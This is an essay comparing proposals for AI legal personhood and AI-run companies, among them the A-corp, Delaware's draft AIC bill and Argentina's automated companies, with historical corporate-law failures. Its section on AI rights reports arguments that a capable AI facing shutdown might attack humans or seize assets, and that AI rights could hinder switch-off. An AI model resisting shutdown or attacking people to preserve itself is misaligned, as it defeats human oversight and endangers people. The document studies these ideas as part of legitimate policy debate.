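In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. A human trustee who mismanages the money may have to repay it. An AI would have nothing to repay it with, but Solum thought insurance could solve this problem. He considered separately whether an AI could ever deserve constitutional rights.

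In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a new legal status for robots, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of personhood would fit. They said a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, while the status of a company assumes that humans are behind the company. The Commission did not propose the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

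Starting in 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company with no owner. To create one, Dana would set up Skylark as an LLC, sign an agreement binding it to follow the AI agent's decisions, give the company the drones and then resign as its only member. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days, but Bayern thought the founding agreement could override this rule in some states. Two LLCs might also own each other. Other lawyers doubted that courts would accept these arrangements.

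In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that criminals could use companies controlled by algorithms, which would have no human controller for the law to punish. He did not expect legislatures to prevent this, because states and countries compete to attract company registrations and mostly do not check who controls the companies they register.

### Rights for the AI itself

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that giving AI systems rights could make humans safer. Unlike arguments for AI rights based on the possibility that the systems are conscious and can suffer, this one would apply even if they felt nothing. It concerns future AI systems that are as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. If humans can switch off such a system or take what it has earned at any time, it has a reason to attack them before they do. Humans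 who expect this have a reason to switch it off first.

One proposal is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue to enforce them, so that humans and AI systems both gain from continued peace. Suppose an AI could seize $50 million by attacking people, after which nobody would deal with it again, or earn $10 million a year by working for them. Peace is the better choice only if the AI can keep its earnings and expects to go on trading for more than five years. The argument is much weaker for an AI powerful enough to take everything, or one that no longer needs anything humans can offer.

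Yuval Noah Harari, Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have worried that AI rights would make it harder to switch AI systems off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety. They argue that even if an AI had a right to continue existing, the law would let humans suspend it if it were dangerous, provided that they stored its weights and current state and periodically reviewed the decision. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Alexander and Simon take no position on whether anyone should build an AI that deserves such rights.

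The review would often have to follow the suspension, because an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would end before a hearing could start.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues make a more limited proposal, the A-corp (short for "algorithmic corporation"). AI agents could run the company, which could own property, make contracts and appear in court, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. This would establish thin identity, the link between an AI's act and a person. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

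The owner would give the company's digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited versions of it to other agents. If Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, managed an A-corp, it might give a purchasing agent a certificate to order up to $500 of stock a week. An order for $5,000 would not bind the company, and a supplier could discover this by checking the agent's certificate before sending the goods.

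The company would also own the money and computing power that its agents needed, so a court could take them as a penalty. Arbel and colleagues expect the same assets to produce thick identity, meaning a lasting unit with its own coherent goals. A manager that shared the key with an agent with different goals could lose everything the company owned, so it would test and audit its subordinates. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, the surviving A-corps would each behave like a single actor.

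This seems plausible for companies that last for years and make many small mistakes. It is less reassuring for an agent that does serious damage before its company fails. Coherent goals may also be bad, although Arbel and colleagues would reply that a coherent actor at least responds to penalties.

The key also works better for contracts than for injuries. Courts would need another way to attribute harmful acts that don't require a key. Otherwise, agents would have a reason to avoid using the key when they cause harm. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption of A-corps would be enough, and they discuss ways to make it compulsory.

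### Delaware's trial

Delaware is considering a similar kind of company. The plan began with the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), which directed the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents. A sandbox is a trial in which regulators relax some rules for a limited time. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox, Spotlight Delaware reported.

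*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. The bill's trial would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months.

A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the state's chief justice, would normally decide on an application within 30 days. It could exempt applicants from state regulations and licensing rules if the responsible agencies agreed, but not from criminal law, consumer protection law or claims for damages.

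The definitions limit who could take part in the trial. Only an "entity" formed in Delaware could apply, and an individual does not count as one, so Dana would have to set up a company to own the AIC. The AIC could test its service only with "counterparties", which must also be entities. Read literally, this rule would stop an AI shopkeeper like Luna from selling to ordinary shoppers during the trial. Individuals could still be injured, though, for example if a drone hit them.

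Applicants would have to swear that they had the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent, and describe what they would do in an emergency. The draft does not require them to demonstrate that ability, though the committee could ask for more information. The state could suspend a test immediately, and order the company dissolved, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law or harming residents.

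The owner could appeal to the committee, but courts could not review the committee's decision under the state's administrative law. For admissions and expulsions, the draft adds that the decision is not "otherwise appealable". This protects the state's power to stop a dangerous test quickly, but apparently also prevents anyone who thinks the committee has admitted a dangerous company from challenging the decision in court.

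The public could not use Delaware's freedom of information law to get the records that regulators obtained from applicants and participants. Quinn identifies this exemption as a major concern about the plan. Regulators could share the records with other agencies and grand juries, and law enforcement agencies could use them in court. The public would see each company's name, owner and purpose, and the committee would have to publish a final report. An injured person could still ask a court to make the company hand over its own records. But the company would have to keep them for only two years after the trial, while people with claims against a dissolved AIC could have three years to sue.

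### How much money a Delaware AIC would need

Chapter 81 of the draft contains the company law. An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, who would have to keep it "adequately capitalized". This means that the company:

- can continue as a going concern;
- has enough capital for the businesses it is in;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has assets worth more than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum amount;
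- holds at least that minimum in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the secretary of state would set. It does not require insurance.

Suppose the minimum were $100,000, and Skylark were an AIC with $120,000 in cash, drones worth $300,000 and debts of $250,000. Its assets of $420,000 would exceed the $350,000 needed to cover its debts and the minimum, so it would pass the tests that depend on the minimum. It would still be a matter of judgement whether that was enough capital for flying drones over people. If a court then awarded an injured pedestrian $1 million, Skylark's liabilities would rise to $1.25 million, and it would be $930,000 short of covering them and the minimum.

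It is unclear who would cover the shortfall. Under section 81-303, an AIC's debts are its own, and its member is not liable for them merely for being a member. But section 81-402 requires the member to add whatever capital the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets creditors, who would include the pedestrian, enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make the member pay the missing $930,000, so limited liability would give the member very little protection.

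That is probably not what the drafters intended. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the proposal is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. A court might therefore decide that the duty covers ordinary business losses but not a large award of damages. The legislature could settle this in a sentence, and should, because the pedestrian's compensation may depend on it. Even if the duty were read literally, the member during the trial would be another company, which could pay no more than it owned. Applicants would have to show that they were adequately capitalised themselves.

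### When the owner of an AIC would be liable

As long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, a claimant could not make the member pay just by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. If it was not, those arguments would be available. Two exceptions would apply even to a well-funded AIC:

- The member used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law".
- The member caused or allowed it to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

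"Willful" here also covers people who should have known that the law prohibited what they were doing. But the member must have "used" the company to break the law, so the exception might not apply if Skylark's agent decided by itself to fly through closed airspace. The pedestrian could still sue the member for its own carelessness, because the draft leaves in place other law on a member's conduct.

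The member would also owe the AIC a duty of care, but only the member could sue in the AIC's name.

The most original part of the draft covers what an AI agent knows and intends. Delaware law would presume that the agent and its company know anything the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. This is close to one of the methods Ayres and Balkin proposed, and it would make it much easier to find a guilty mind at a firm like Northgate.

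The presumption about knowledge is very broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great deal. It might suit a claim for damages better than a criminal charge. A federal court trying a spoofing case would not have to apply either presumption.

The draft also seems meant to prevent ownerless companies, since an AIC with no member would have to dissolve. One AIC could not be the member of another. But the text does not expressly stop an AIC from buying the ordinary LLC that is its own member, which would create a loop much like the one Bayern described. The committee could refuse to allow this during the trial, but a permanent law would need a rule against it.

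### The arguments in Delaware and Washington

Supporters of the bill say that AI agents are already doing business and that the law should be updated to reflect this. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the commission that a new kind of company would also bring in fees. Company taxes and fees already provide about a third of the state's revenue.

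Zeberkiewicz said the liability shield is the main attraction for businesses and compared it to that of any LLC. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that law professor Andrew Baker called the shield excessively generous and thought its justification underdeveloped. If courts read the duty to add capital literally, however, an AIC's owner would have less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC.

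On 26 October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents. He asked how the state had assessed safety and what part industry had played, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Its supporters expect to introduce it in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

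### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, Argentina's government proposed a bill that would allow companies with no human participation. It would replace the country's 1972 companies law and recognise "automated companies" and decentralised autonomous organisations. iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) describes them as digital entities that autonomous systems would run using blockchain.

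Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate in June. He said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Specialists interviewed for *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial* (Brovelli) ranged from optimists to people who wanted someone to supervise the AI agents.

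The government backed down in August, and its revised plan requires a company run by AI to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). An injured party could then identify who is responsible, whether or not that person can stop the software.

### The case against

Harari objected to AI legal persons at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Humans have always made the decisions for existing legal persons. An AI could make its own, so he thinks governments would be creating something new, even if they used a familiar legal form. Chesterman rejects the comparison with companies for much the same reason.

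The most detailed recent attack is *The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute. They first consider the kind of personhood that humans have, which they think requires consciousness and a unified experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for whoever has it. They argue that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious system would lack a person's single lasting self if it consisted of a changing set of copies.

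They also predict that giving AI the kind of personhood companies have would be a slippery slope to further rights. Unlike a company, an AI can argue for its own rights and is easy to mistake for a human. It can also copy itself, so if AI systems gained the vote, they could soon outnumber human voters. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, calls companies run by AI a "massive shortcut" to this outcome. American companies can spend money to influence elections, and he argues that an AI in charge of one would inherit that right.

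This is not quite correct in law, because the company, not the AI, would hold the right, just as it does when a human runs it. Under Delaware's draft, the owner could also retrain the agent or dissolve the company. But Hoel's argument does not depend much on who holds the right. If the owner takes the profits and never looks at the decisions, an AI would in practice choose which candidates the money supported. A legislature could address this danger by banning political spending by AI-run companies. The wider prediction, that each right will lead to the next, is harder to assess.

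Hoel and Aguirre want humans to control every AI system. They would also require AI systems to be registered and to keep records of their decisions that people can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. These registration and record-keeping requirements overlap with the A-corp's public record of owners and with Delaware's rule that an AI manager must document every action. Both sides therefore want to trace what an AI did, but they disagree about whether an AI should ever run a company.

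Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and natural features. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

Such laws might not affect a Delaware AIC, because the company would be the legal person and the AI only its manager. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even that might not stop an AI-managed Delaware company from operating in Ohio, since American states normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it.

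## Do the proposals repeat known mistakes?

People who write rules for AI-run companies can look up how similar rules worked for ordinary companies. Two of the proposals are written as legal text, the draft for the Delaware General Assembly and the May 2026 draft of Argentina's new companies law, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). The A-corp is an academic proposal whose terms have not been drafted as legal clauses. The Argentine text may already be out of date, because El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to change it, mainly the part on automated companies.

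### Too little capital

William Carlton's taxi companies each had two cabs and the minimum insurance, and New York's highest court left it to the legislature to demand more. Delaware's draft partly does so. An AIC must have "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged", and its owner loses some protection if it falls short. Section 81-407 also bars payments to the owner that would leave the company with too little capital. But the draft requires no insurance, and the minimum capital could turn out to be $10,000 or $10 million.

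Argentina's May draft is weaker. Under Article 14, an automated company "responde con su patrimonio", meaning it pays for harm caused by its AI agents from its own assets. The article sets no minimum for those assets and requires no insurance, while Article 18 limits the owners' liability to the contributions they promised. A company with $1,000 that caused a $1 million injury would therefore pay at most $1,000. Article 3 helps a little, because it lets a court disregard a company used to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent, but courts would have to apply it narrowly.

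Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability by default and rely on courts to pierce the veil of A-corps that have too little money. In Thompson's figures, courts have rarely pierced the veil for accident victims on that ground. Arbel and colleagues say the law could make owners fully liable if experience shows a need, but the first people hurt would bear losses before the law changed.

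Supporters of the Delaware draft can correctly reply that current law is no better. An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital, and its owner can already leave the decisions to an AI agent, as Dana did with Skylark. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* similarly reports that Argentine law does not address the use of these tools. But an owner who dislikes the AIC's capital rule can keep the LLC. The rule will therefore bind only those who choose it, unless Delaware extends it to every company that an AI agent runs in practice.

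### Splitting one business among many companies

An owner with $25 million and 100 AI agents could put only $250,000 at risk in any one accident by giving each agent its own AIC. Delaware's draft charges each AIC an annual tax of $1,000, so the 99 extra AICs would cost $99,000 a year, which is cheap protection for $24.75 million. A high minimum capital requirement would limit this better than the tax, because at $1 million per AIC the owner could afford only 25.

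The ban on one AIC owning another prevents chains of AICs. The draft doesn't stop one owner from holding 100 of them directly, although the committee that runs the trial could refuse the applications.

Argentina's May draft would loosen an existing safeguard. Current law forbids a one-owner company from setting up another, but Article 24 of the draft would allow one-owner companies to be members of each other.

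Arbel and colleagues expect little splitting, because each new A-corp would have registration and capital costs and would make the business harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a telephone company has much less to gain from splitting its customer service than Carlton had from splitting his taxi business, which limited his liability for accidents. The costs would also have to be substantial to deter splitting, and Arbel and colleagues do not propose a figure.

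Zucca considers it necessary to add up liability across all the companies that one person controls, but none of the three proposals does this. Argentina could do it with a short amendment, since Article 25 already defines control as having enough votes or a "dominant influence".

### Owners who look away

Courts have usually looked for interference before holding an owner liable, which gives the owner of an AI-run business a reason to leave it alone. Delaware's draft weakens that incentive. If the AIC has enough capital, its owner doesn't lose protection just for checking the agent's work every day. An owner who didn't know the company was doing business outside its stated purpose is still liable if they "should have known".

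Another part of the draft still gives owners a reason not to monitor the agent. Either the owner or the AI agent may decide to pay out the company's money, and the owner is liable for an improper payment only if they knew it broke the rules. An owner who leaves the decision to the agent and never reads the accounts is therefore less likely to be held liable than one who reads them.

By definition, an AI agent must work "without routine human supervision or intervention", and a court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days. Read literally, these rules mean that an agent its owner routinely supervises might not count as an AI agent, so the owner could lose the company. The drafters presumably meant to describe what the software can do, and a few extra words would make that clear.

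Under Article 3 of the Argentine draft, owners who took part in wrongdoing are personally responsible according to the degree of their involvement and knowledge ("el grado de su intervención y de su conocimiento"). This is fair to someone with a 1% share, but a sole owner can reduce both their involvement and their knowledge to almost nothing by not looking.

The A-corp has the best standard of the three. Its owners could be responsible where they "could reasonably have averted AI harm", which depends on what an owner could have done rather than what the owner did. But an owner can make prevention impracticable by starting more agents than anyone can watch, so a court would have to ask whether it was reasonable to start so many.

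### No person to blame

Every AIC in Delaware would need a "member representative", a human who acts for the owner. It would have to give that person's name to its registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The representative would consent to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. But the draft gives the representative no duty to supervise the AI agent and no power to switch it off. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, by contrast, holds the person it names accountable for assigned responsibilities.

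The draft's presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends are more useful. Section 81-301 makes the AI manager a legal agent of the company, so a claimant could argue that the manager's presumed intent is also the company's, without having to find a human who shared it. If that argument succeeded, only the company would pay.

Argentina's May draft names no responsible person. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the government's allies revived the bill in a Senate committee in August despite the criticism. The government's revised plan would add a responsible person. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. Either proposal would improve on the May draft if the person named had the authority to stop the agent.

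Supporters mainly argue that a registered company is easier to sue than an anonymous agent. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues write that the law can penalise an agent whose money and computing power are held in a registered A-corp in ways it cannot penalise "an anonymous swarm of copies". This is a good argument about agents that nobody can trace, but a weaker one about agents like Air Canada's or OpenAI's, since claimants could already find those companies.

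People who prefer to run agents anonymously also have little reason to register unless the law makes them. In the compulsory system that Arbel and colleagues favour, businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and a business that didn't might share liability for harm the agent caused. Neither the Delaware draft nor the Argentine one has such a rule.

### Hidden owners

A register helps an injured person only if it leads to a human. With ordinary companies, it often does not.

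International standards against money laundering require firms that set up companies to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how they tested whether these firms comply. They posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in about 180 countries.

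They varied the emails at random to compare how the firms treated different customers. Some came from an apparently harmless customer in a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from someone who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or from someone whose profile suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

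Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. At that rate, a customer who received ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one firm that asked for nothing. Several of the other results were surprising:

- Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.
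- Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them.
- Firms replied less often to the customer who looked like a terrorist financier, but some still offered that customer an anonymous company.
- An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Many firms also never replied, perhaps because they were suspicious. Even so, the experiment shows that a disclosure rule achieves little if the people who collect the names do not check them, and an AI agent could send the same emails in an afternoon.

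The United States tried to solve the problem with the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021. From 2024, most small companies had to tell the Treasury which humans owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. This database was open to investigators but not to the public. In March 2025, after lawsuits and complaints about the burden on small businesses, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only some foreign companies still have to report.

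This retreat leaves a gap in Delaware's draft. An AIC's public certificate must state "the name of the member", but the member can be a Delaware LLC. As Arbel and colleagues note, an LLC's founding document does not have to name its owners. Dana could therefore own Skylark through Skylark Holdings LLC without Dana's name becoming public. During the trial, no certificate would name a human owner, because only entities could take part. The draft requires the application form to ask about the applicant's "key personnel", a term it does not define, but does not expressly require the form to ask about owners.

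The draft offers some protection by letting the secretary of state require registered agents to verify the identity of the people they deal with, and by letting a court bar dishonest agents from the business. A better rule would require the certificate to name the humans who own or control the member.

Argentina's May draft is stricter than its critics suggest. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues complain that the bill has no registries, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners. They are right about the keys, but Article 7 creates a free public file for each company, and Article 11 requires most types of company to publish their owners' names. Article 20 bans hidden owners and people who lend their names to others, and Article 21 makes both liable without limit. As in Delaware, though, the published owner can be another company, and unlimited liability is a strong deterrent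 to hidden owners only if somebody finds them.

A-corps would avoid the mistake in principle, because a sale would take effect only once the new human owner's name was on the public record. The registry would still need to check that the names were real, since Findley and colleagues found that many private firms do not check.

### Competition between legal homes

Founders of an American company can usually choose which state's law governs its internal affairs by forming it in that state, even if it does all its business elsewhere. States earn fees from these companies, so they have a reason to offer rules that founders like.

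New Jersey was the first to do this on a large scale. In 1889 it began letting companies own shares in other companies, which most states did not allow. This made it much easier to combine competitors into one group, and Standard Oil reorganised as a New Jersey company ten years later. Fees from companies soon paid for much of the state's budget. Delaware copied New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged less.

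In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, persuaded the legislature to pass strict laws against monopolies. Companies began incorporating in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years, but it never recovered its lead in incorporations. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis later described the competition between states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

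In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware was leading a "race for the bottom", because managers choose where to incorporate and so states favour managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if its state's law let managers cheat them. The company would then find it harder to raise money, so competition between states should lead to better law. Lawyers still disagree about whether Cary was right.

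The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines (2001) found that between 1981 and 1996 Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that in the 1990s the advantage was limited to small firms and had disappeared by the end of the decade.

Both sides of this debate focus on shareholders, but for AI-run companies the people who matter most are the strangers a company might injure. Even if Winter is right, share prices reflect only what investors gain and lose, and investors gain if the law lets a company leave its accident costs with strangers. Competition therefore gives states no reason to protect, for example, a pedestrian who could be hit by a company's falling drone but owns no shares in the company.

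Delaware's draft would extend this effect beyond the state. Under section 81-104, Delaware law would determine whether an AIC's owner is liable for its debts. If Skylark's drone hit someone in Ohio, Ohio law might determine whether Skylark was at fault, but Delaware law would determine whether Skylark's owner had to pay. The committee could also agree with other states and countries to let each other's test companies operate, which could spread good standards or weak ones.

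Delaware's secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez, called a new type of company "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on more than two million companies already bring the state over $2 billion a year, and that Elon Musk and others have attacked its reputation as a legal home. If founders created 100,000 AICs, the annual tax would bring in $100 million. An owner who split one business among 100 AICs would pay the state 100 times as much, so Delaware would profit from the splitting that leaves victims unpaid. The annual tax also has "first priority" if an AIC becomes insolvent, so the state would be paid before anyone the AIC had injured.

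Argentina has similar ambitions. Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026), an article in favour of the bill, says the bill aims to make the country attractive for digital investment. Article 2 of the May draft would stop the public registries from restricting what the law allows or adding conditions to it, so they could not set stricter rules for automated companies.

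Supporters can answer that a trial is small and easy to reverse, which is largely true in Delaware. The secretary of state could end a test immediately, and the act would expire 36 months after it became law unless legislators extended it. Patibanda-Sanchez says the whole reason for a test is to learn what happens before making the law permanent. Delaware's approach is much better than New Jersey's.

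A law like this becomes harder to reverse once the state depends on the fees, as happened in New Jersey. Officials already hope to make AICs permanent if the test goes well. The committee that will report on the test includes the secretary of state, who wants the revenue, so an independent evaluator would be more credible. The legislature should also decide what happens to claims when the act expires, because people may have three years to sue a dissolved AIC.

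The A-corp would be less exposed to competition if its registry were national. Arbel and colleagues see arguments for a federal registry but do not defend one in detail, and they think existing state registries could do the job. They also want countries to recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. The A-corp's exposure to competition would then depend on how strict those standards were.

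### Rights that outgrow their first purpose

American judges gave companies constitutional rights on top of their ordinary legal powers, often in cases about something much narrower.

In 1816 New Hampshire tried to turn Dartmouth College, which had a royal charter of 1769, into a state university. The Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the charter was a contract that the state could not rewrite. Business companies had charters too, so they gained the same protection. Justice Joseph Story suggested that a state granting a charter could reserve the power to change it later. States began to do this, and so does Delaware's draft, under which the legislature "may amend or repeal all or part of this chapter at any time".

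*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) was a dispute over taxes on a railway's fences. Before the lawyers argued the case, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to companies. The country had adopted the amendment in 1868, mainly to protect formerly enslaved people. The court decided the case on other grounds and never explained Waite's remark, which appears only in the court reporter's notes. Later judges still cited the case as authority for that view.

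In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit company wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during a presidential primary campaign. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the government could not stop companies, including for-profit businesses, from spending their own money to support or oppose candidates, as long as they acted independently of the campaigns.

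An AI-run company would probably start with the same rights, since courts have not made them depend on who manages the company. But no court has ruled on a company run by an AI agent, and some of the usual justifications for corporate speech fit it better than others. One is that a company is a group of citizens who should not lose their rights by acting together. This barely describes an AIC, which has a single owner who might never read what the agent publishes. Another is that voters are entitled to hear an argument whoever makes it, and this applies just as well to arguments written by a machine.

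Character.AI has already used this second justification. The family of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers" (quoted in Ehrett, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Ehrett thinks treating AI output as its company's speech is perhaps the most direct route to AI personhood in practice, because nobody would have to decide whether the AI itself has rights.

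A legislature that banned political spending by AI-run companies would therefore have to defend the ban under *Citizens United*, and it might succeed. Federal courts have upheld a ban on election spending by most foreign citizens, on the ground that they are not part of the American political community, and a state could make the same argument about AI agents. The argument would be harder to make if a citizen owned the company and approved the spending.

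Delaware's draft offers some protection, because an AIC has only the powers that help it carry out its stated purpose. A drone delivery company would struggle to justify political advertising, and an owner who knowingly allowed it might lose the liability shield. But an AIC can have "any lawful purpose, regardless of whether for profit", so someone could form one to influence elections. Delaware could abolish AICs by repealing the law, but it could not override the Constitution while they exist. Argentina's May draft makes a company a legal person only to the extent that the companies law provides, though judges could still interpret other laws more generously.

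Arbel and colleagues list the minimum powers an A-corp needs, but not the powers it should never have. This weakens their answer to the fear that AI-run companies will gradually take control of the economy. They reply that humans will still vote, and can tax A-corps or exclude them from important industries. But if A-corps could spend their profits on elections, they could influence those votes. Explicitly excluding political spending would at least give courts a clear rule to assess.

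### The proposals against the record

The marks apply to Delaware's June 2026 draft, Argentina's May 2026 draft, and the A-corp as Arbel and colleagues describe it.

| Known mistake | A-corp | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capital | Repeated. It relies on courts to make owners pay. | Partly avoided. There is a capital test, but no fixed minimum and no compulsory insurance. | Repeated. The company pays from whatever it has. |
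| Splitting a business among many companies | Partly avoided. Each company has set-up costs, but nobody has fixed them. | Partly avoided. AICs cannot own each other, but one owner can have many. | Repeated. One-owner companies can own each other. |
| Rewarding owners who look away | Partly avoided. Owners answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented. | Partly avoided. Supervision is safe, but ignorance still protects owners in places. | Repeated. Liability depends on involvement and knowledge. |
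| No person to blame | Partly avoided. There is a human owner, but nobody has assigned duties. | Partly avoided. There is a named representative without duties. | Repeated. The revised plan would partly avoid it. |
| Hidden owners | Avoided, if the registry checks the names. | Partly avoided. The named owner can be an LLC. | Partly avoided. The law bans hidden owners, but the named owner can be a company. |
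| Competition between legal homes | Partly avoided. A national registry is possible but not essential to the plan. | Repeated. The trial can end, but the state earns more from each new company. | Repeated. Attracting investment is an aim, and registries cannot add conditions. |
| Rights that outgrow their purpose | Repeated. There is no list of excluded powers. | Partly avoided. The state can repeal the law, but an AIC can have a political purpose. | Partly avoided. Personhood extends only as far as the companies law provides. |
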